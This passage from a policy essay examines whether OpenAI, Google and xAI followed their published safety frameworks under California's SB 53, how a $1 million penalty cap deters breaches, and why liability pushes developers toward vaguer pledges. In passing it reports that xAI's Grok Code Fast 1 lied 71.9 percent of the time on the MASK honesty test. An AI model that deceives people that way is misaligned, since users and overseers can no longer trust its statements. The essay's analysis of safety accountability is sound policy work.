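In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having high cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler,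 a former OpenAI employee, both thought the wording was clear.

If the framework was the one OpenAI published under SB 53, a court could decide what it required. OpenAI's good faith wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework, because the exception for reasonable mistakes covers only false statements. But good faith could help persuade a court to keep the penalty low.

The case against Google is less direct. On 12 February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further evaluations before the launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the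 Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model.

That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that Google skipped an evaluation. If Google did the extra tests, it may instead have broken a duty to publish, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. The attorney general could seek internal records that would show which model customers were using.

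At first glance, the third allegation looks the clearest. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Even if the limit did apply, SB 53 can't be used to penalize the release, which came four months before the law took effect.

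Gallagher doesn't mention any response from California's attorney general, and complains that "no one is making" the companies follow their own rules. The Midas Project is an advocacy group judging companies from outside, and an official might find good explanations in the companies' records. But the OpenAI dispute is mainly about published text, so the attorney general could give a view on it without a long investigation.

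### What a $1 million ceiling deters

Gallagher points out that $1 million means little to a company valued at $730 billion, as OpenAI was at the time. Deterrence depends more on what a company gains from the breach than on its size. In the earlier example, skipping two months of testing saved a developer $40 million. SB 53 doesn't take that gain away, so a single $1 million penalty would leave the developer $39 million better off even if it were certain to be caught. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the penalty would deter only a breach worth less than $250,000.

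The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which the statute does not specify. If each of the 60 missing days of testing counted as one violation, the maximum would be $60 million. The developer should then keep its pledge if it thought the chance of paying the full $60 million was above two in three. If a court counted one violation for the model and another for a false statement about it, the maximum would be $2 million.

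If a case against a company succeeded, investors could use the findings to argue that the company had misled them, and a government customer could ask for its money back. These effects would be largest for a listed company that had described its testing in detail, and small for a private one that had said almost nothing.

### Fewer promises, and vaguer ones

Developers can reduce all these risks by promising less. For example, Gallagher describes the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with categories of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Breaching only the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore not count as failing to follow the legally required framework. Lying about following the policy could still be illegal, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic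 risk.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that in the prospectus Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, it would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry. Lawyers preparing a share sale have a strong reason to remove promises that might embarrass the company later.

Some of this loss is acceptable. A promise to make safety the highest priority gives the public very little, so a company improves its pledge when it replaces ten such promises with one about testing dates, which outsiders can at least check.

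But liability doesn't push companies towards such promises. It falls most heavily on precise statements because they are the easiest to prove false, so a company that chooses its own words will prefer "meaningful testing" to "two months". Anthropic's compliance framework suggests that companies respond to liability by making vaguer statements.

Gallagher's remedy is to have someone other than the developer write the standard. In the United States, a private board of specialists, overseen by the SEC, writes the accounting rules used in company audits. Like Dean Ball's private certifiers, such a board for AI would avoid leaving technical standards to legislators, but developers would employ many of the people qualified to sit on it.

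A certificate needs much less than a full set of technical standards. An agency could issue a form with fixed questions about the dates and versions that a useful certificate has to include. The developer would still decide how much time to promise for testing, but it would have to give dates where the form asks for them instead of a statement of its values.
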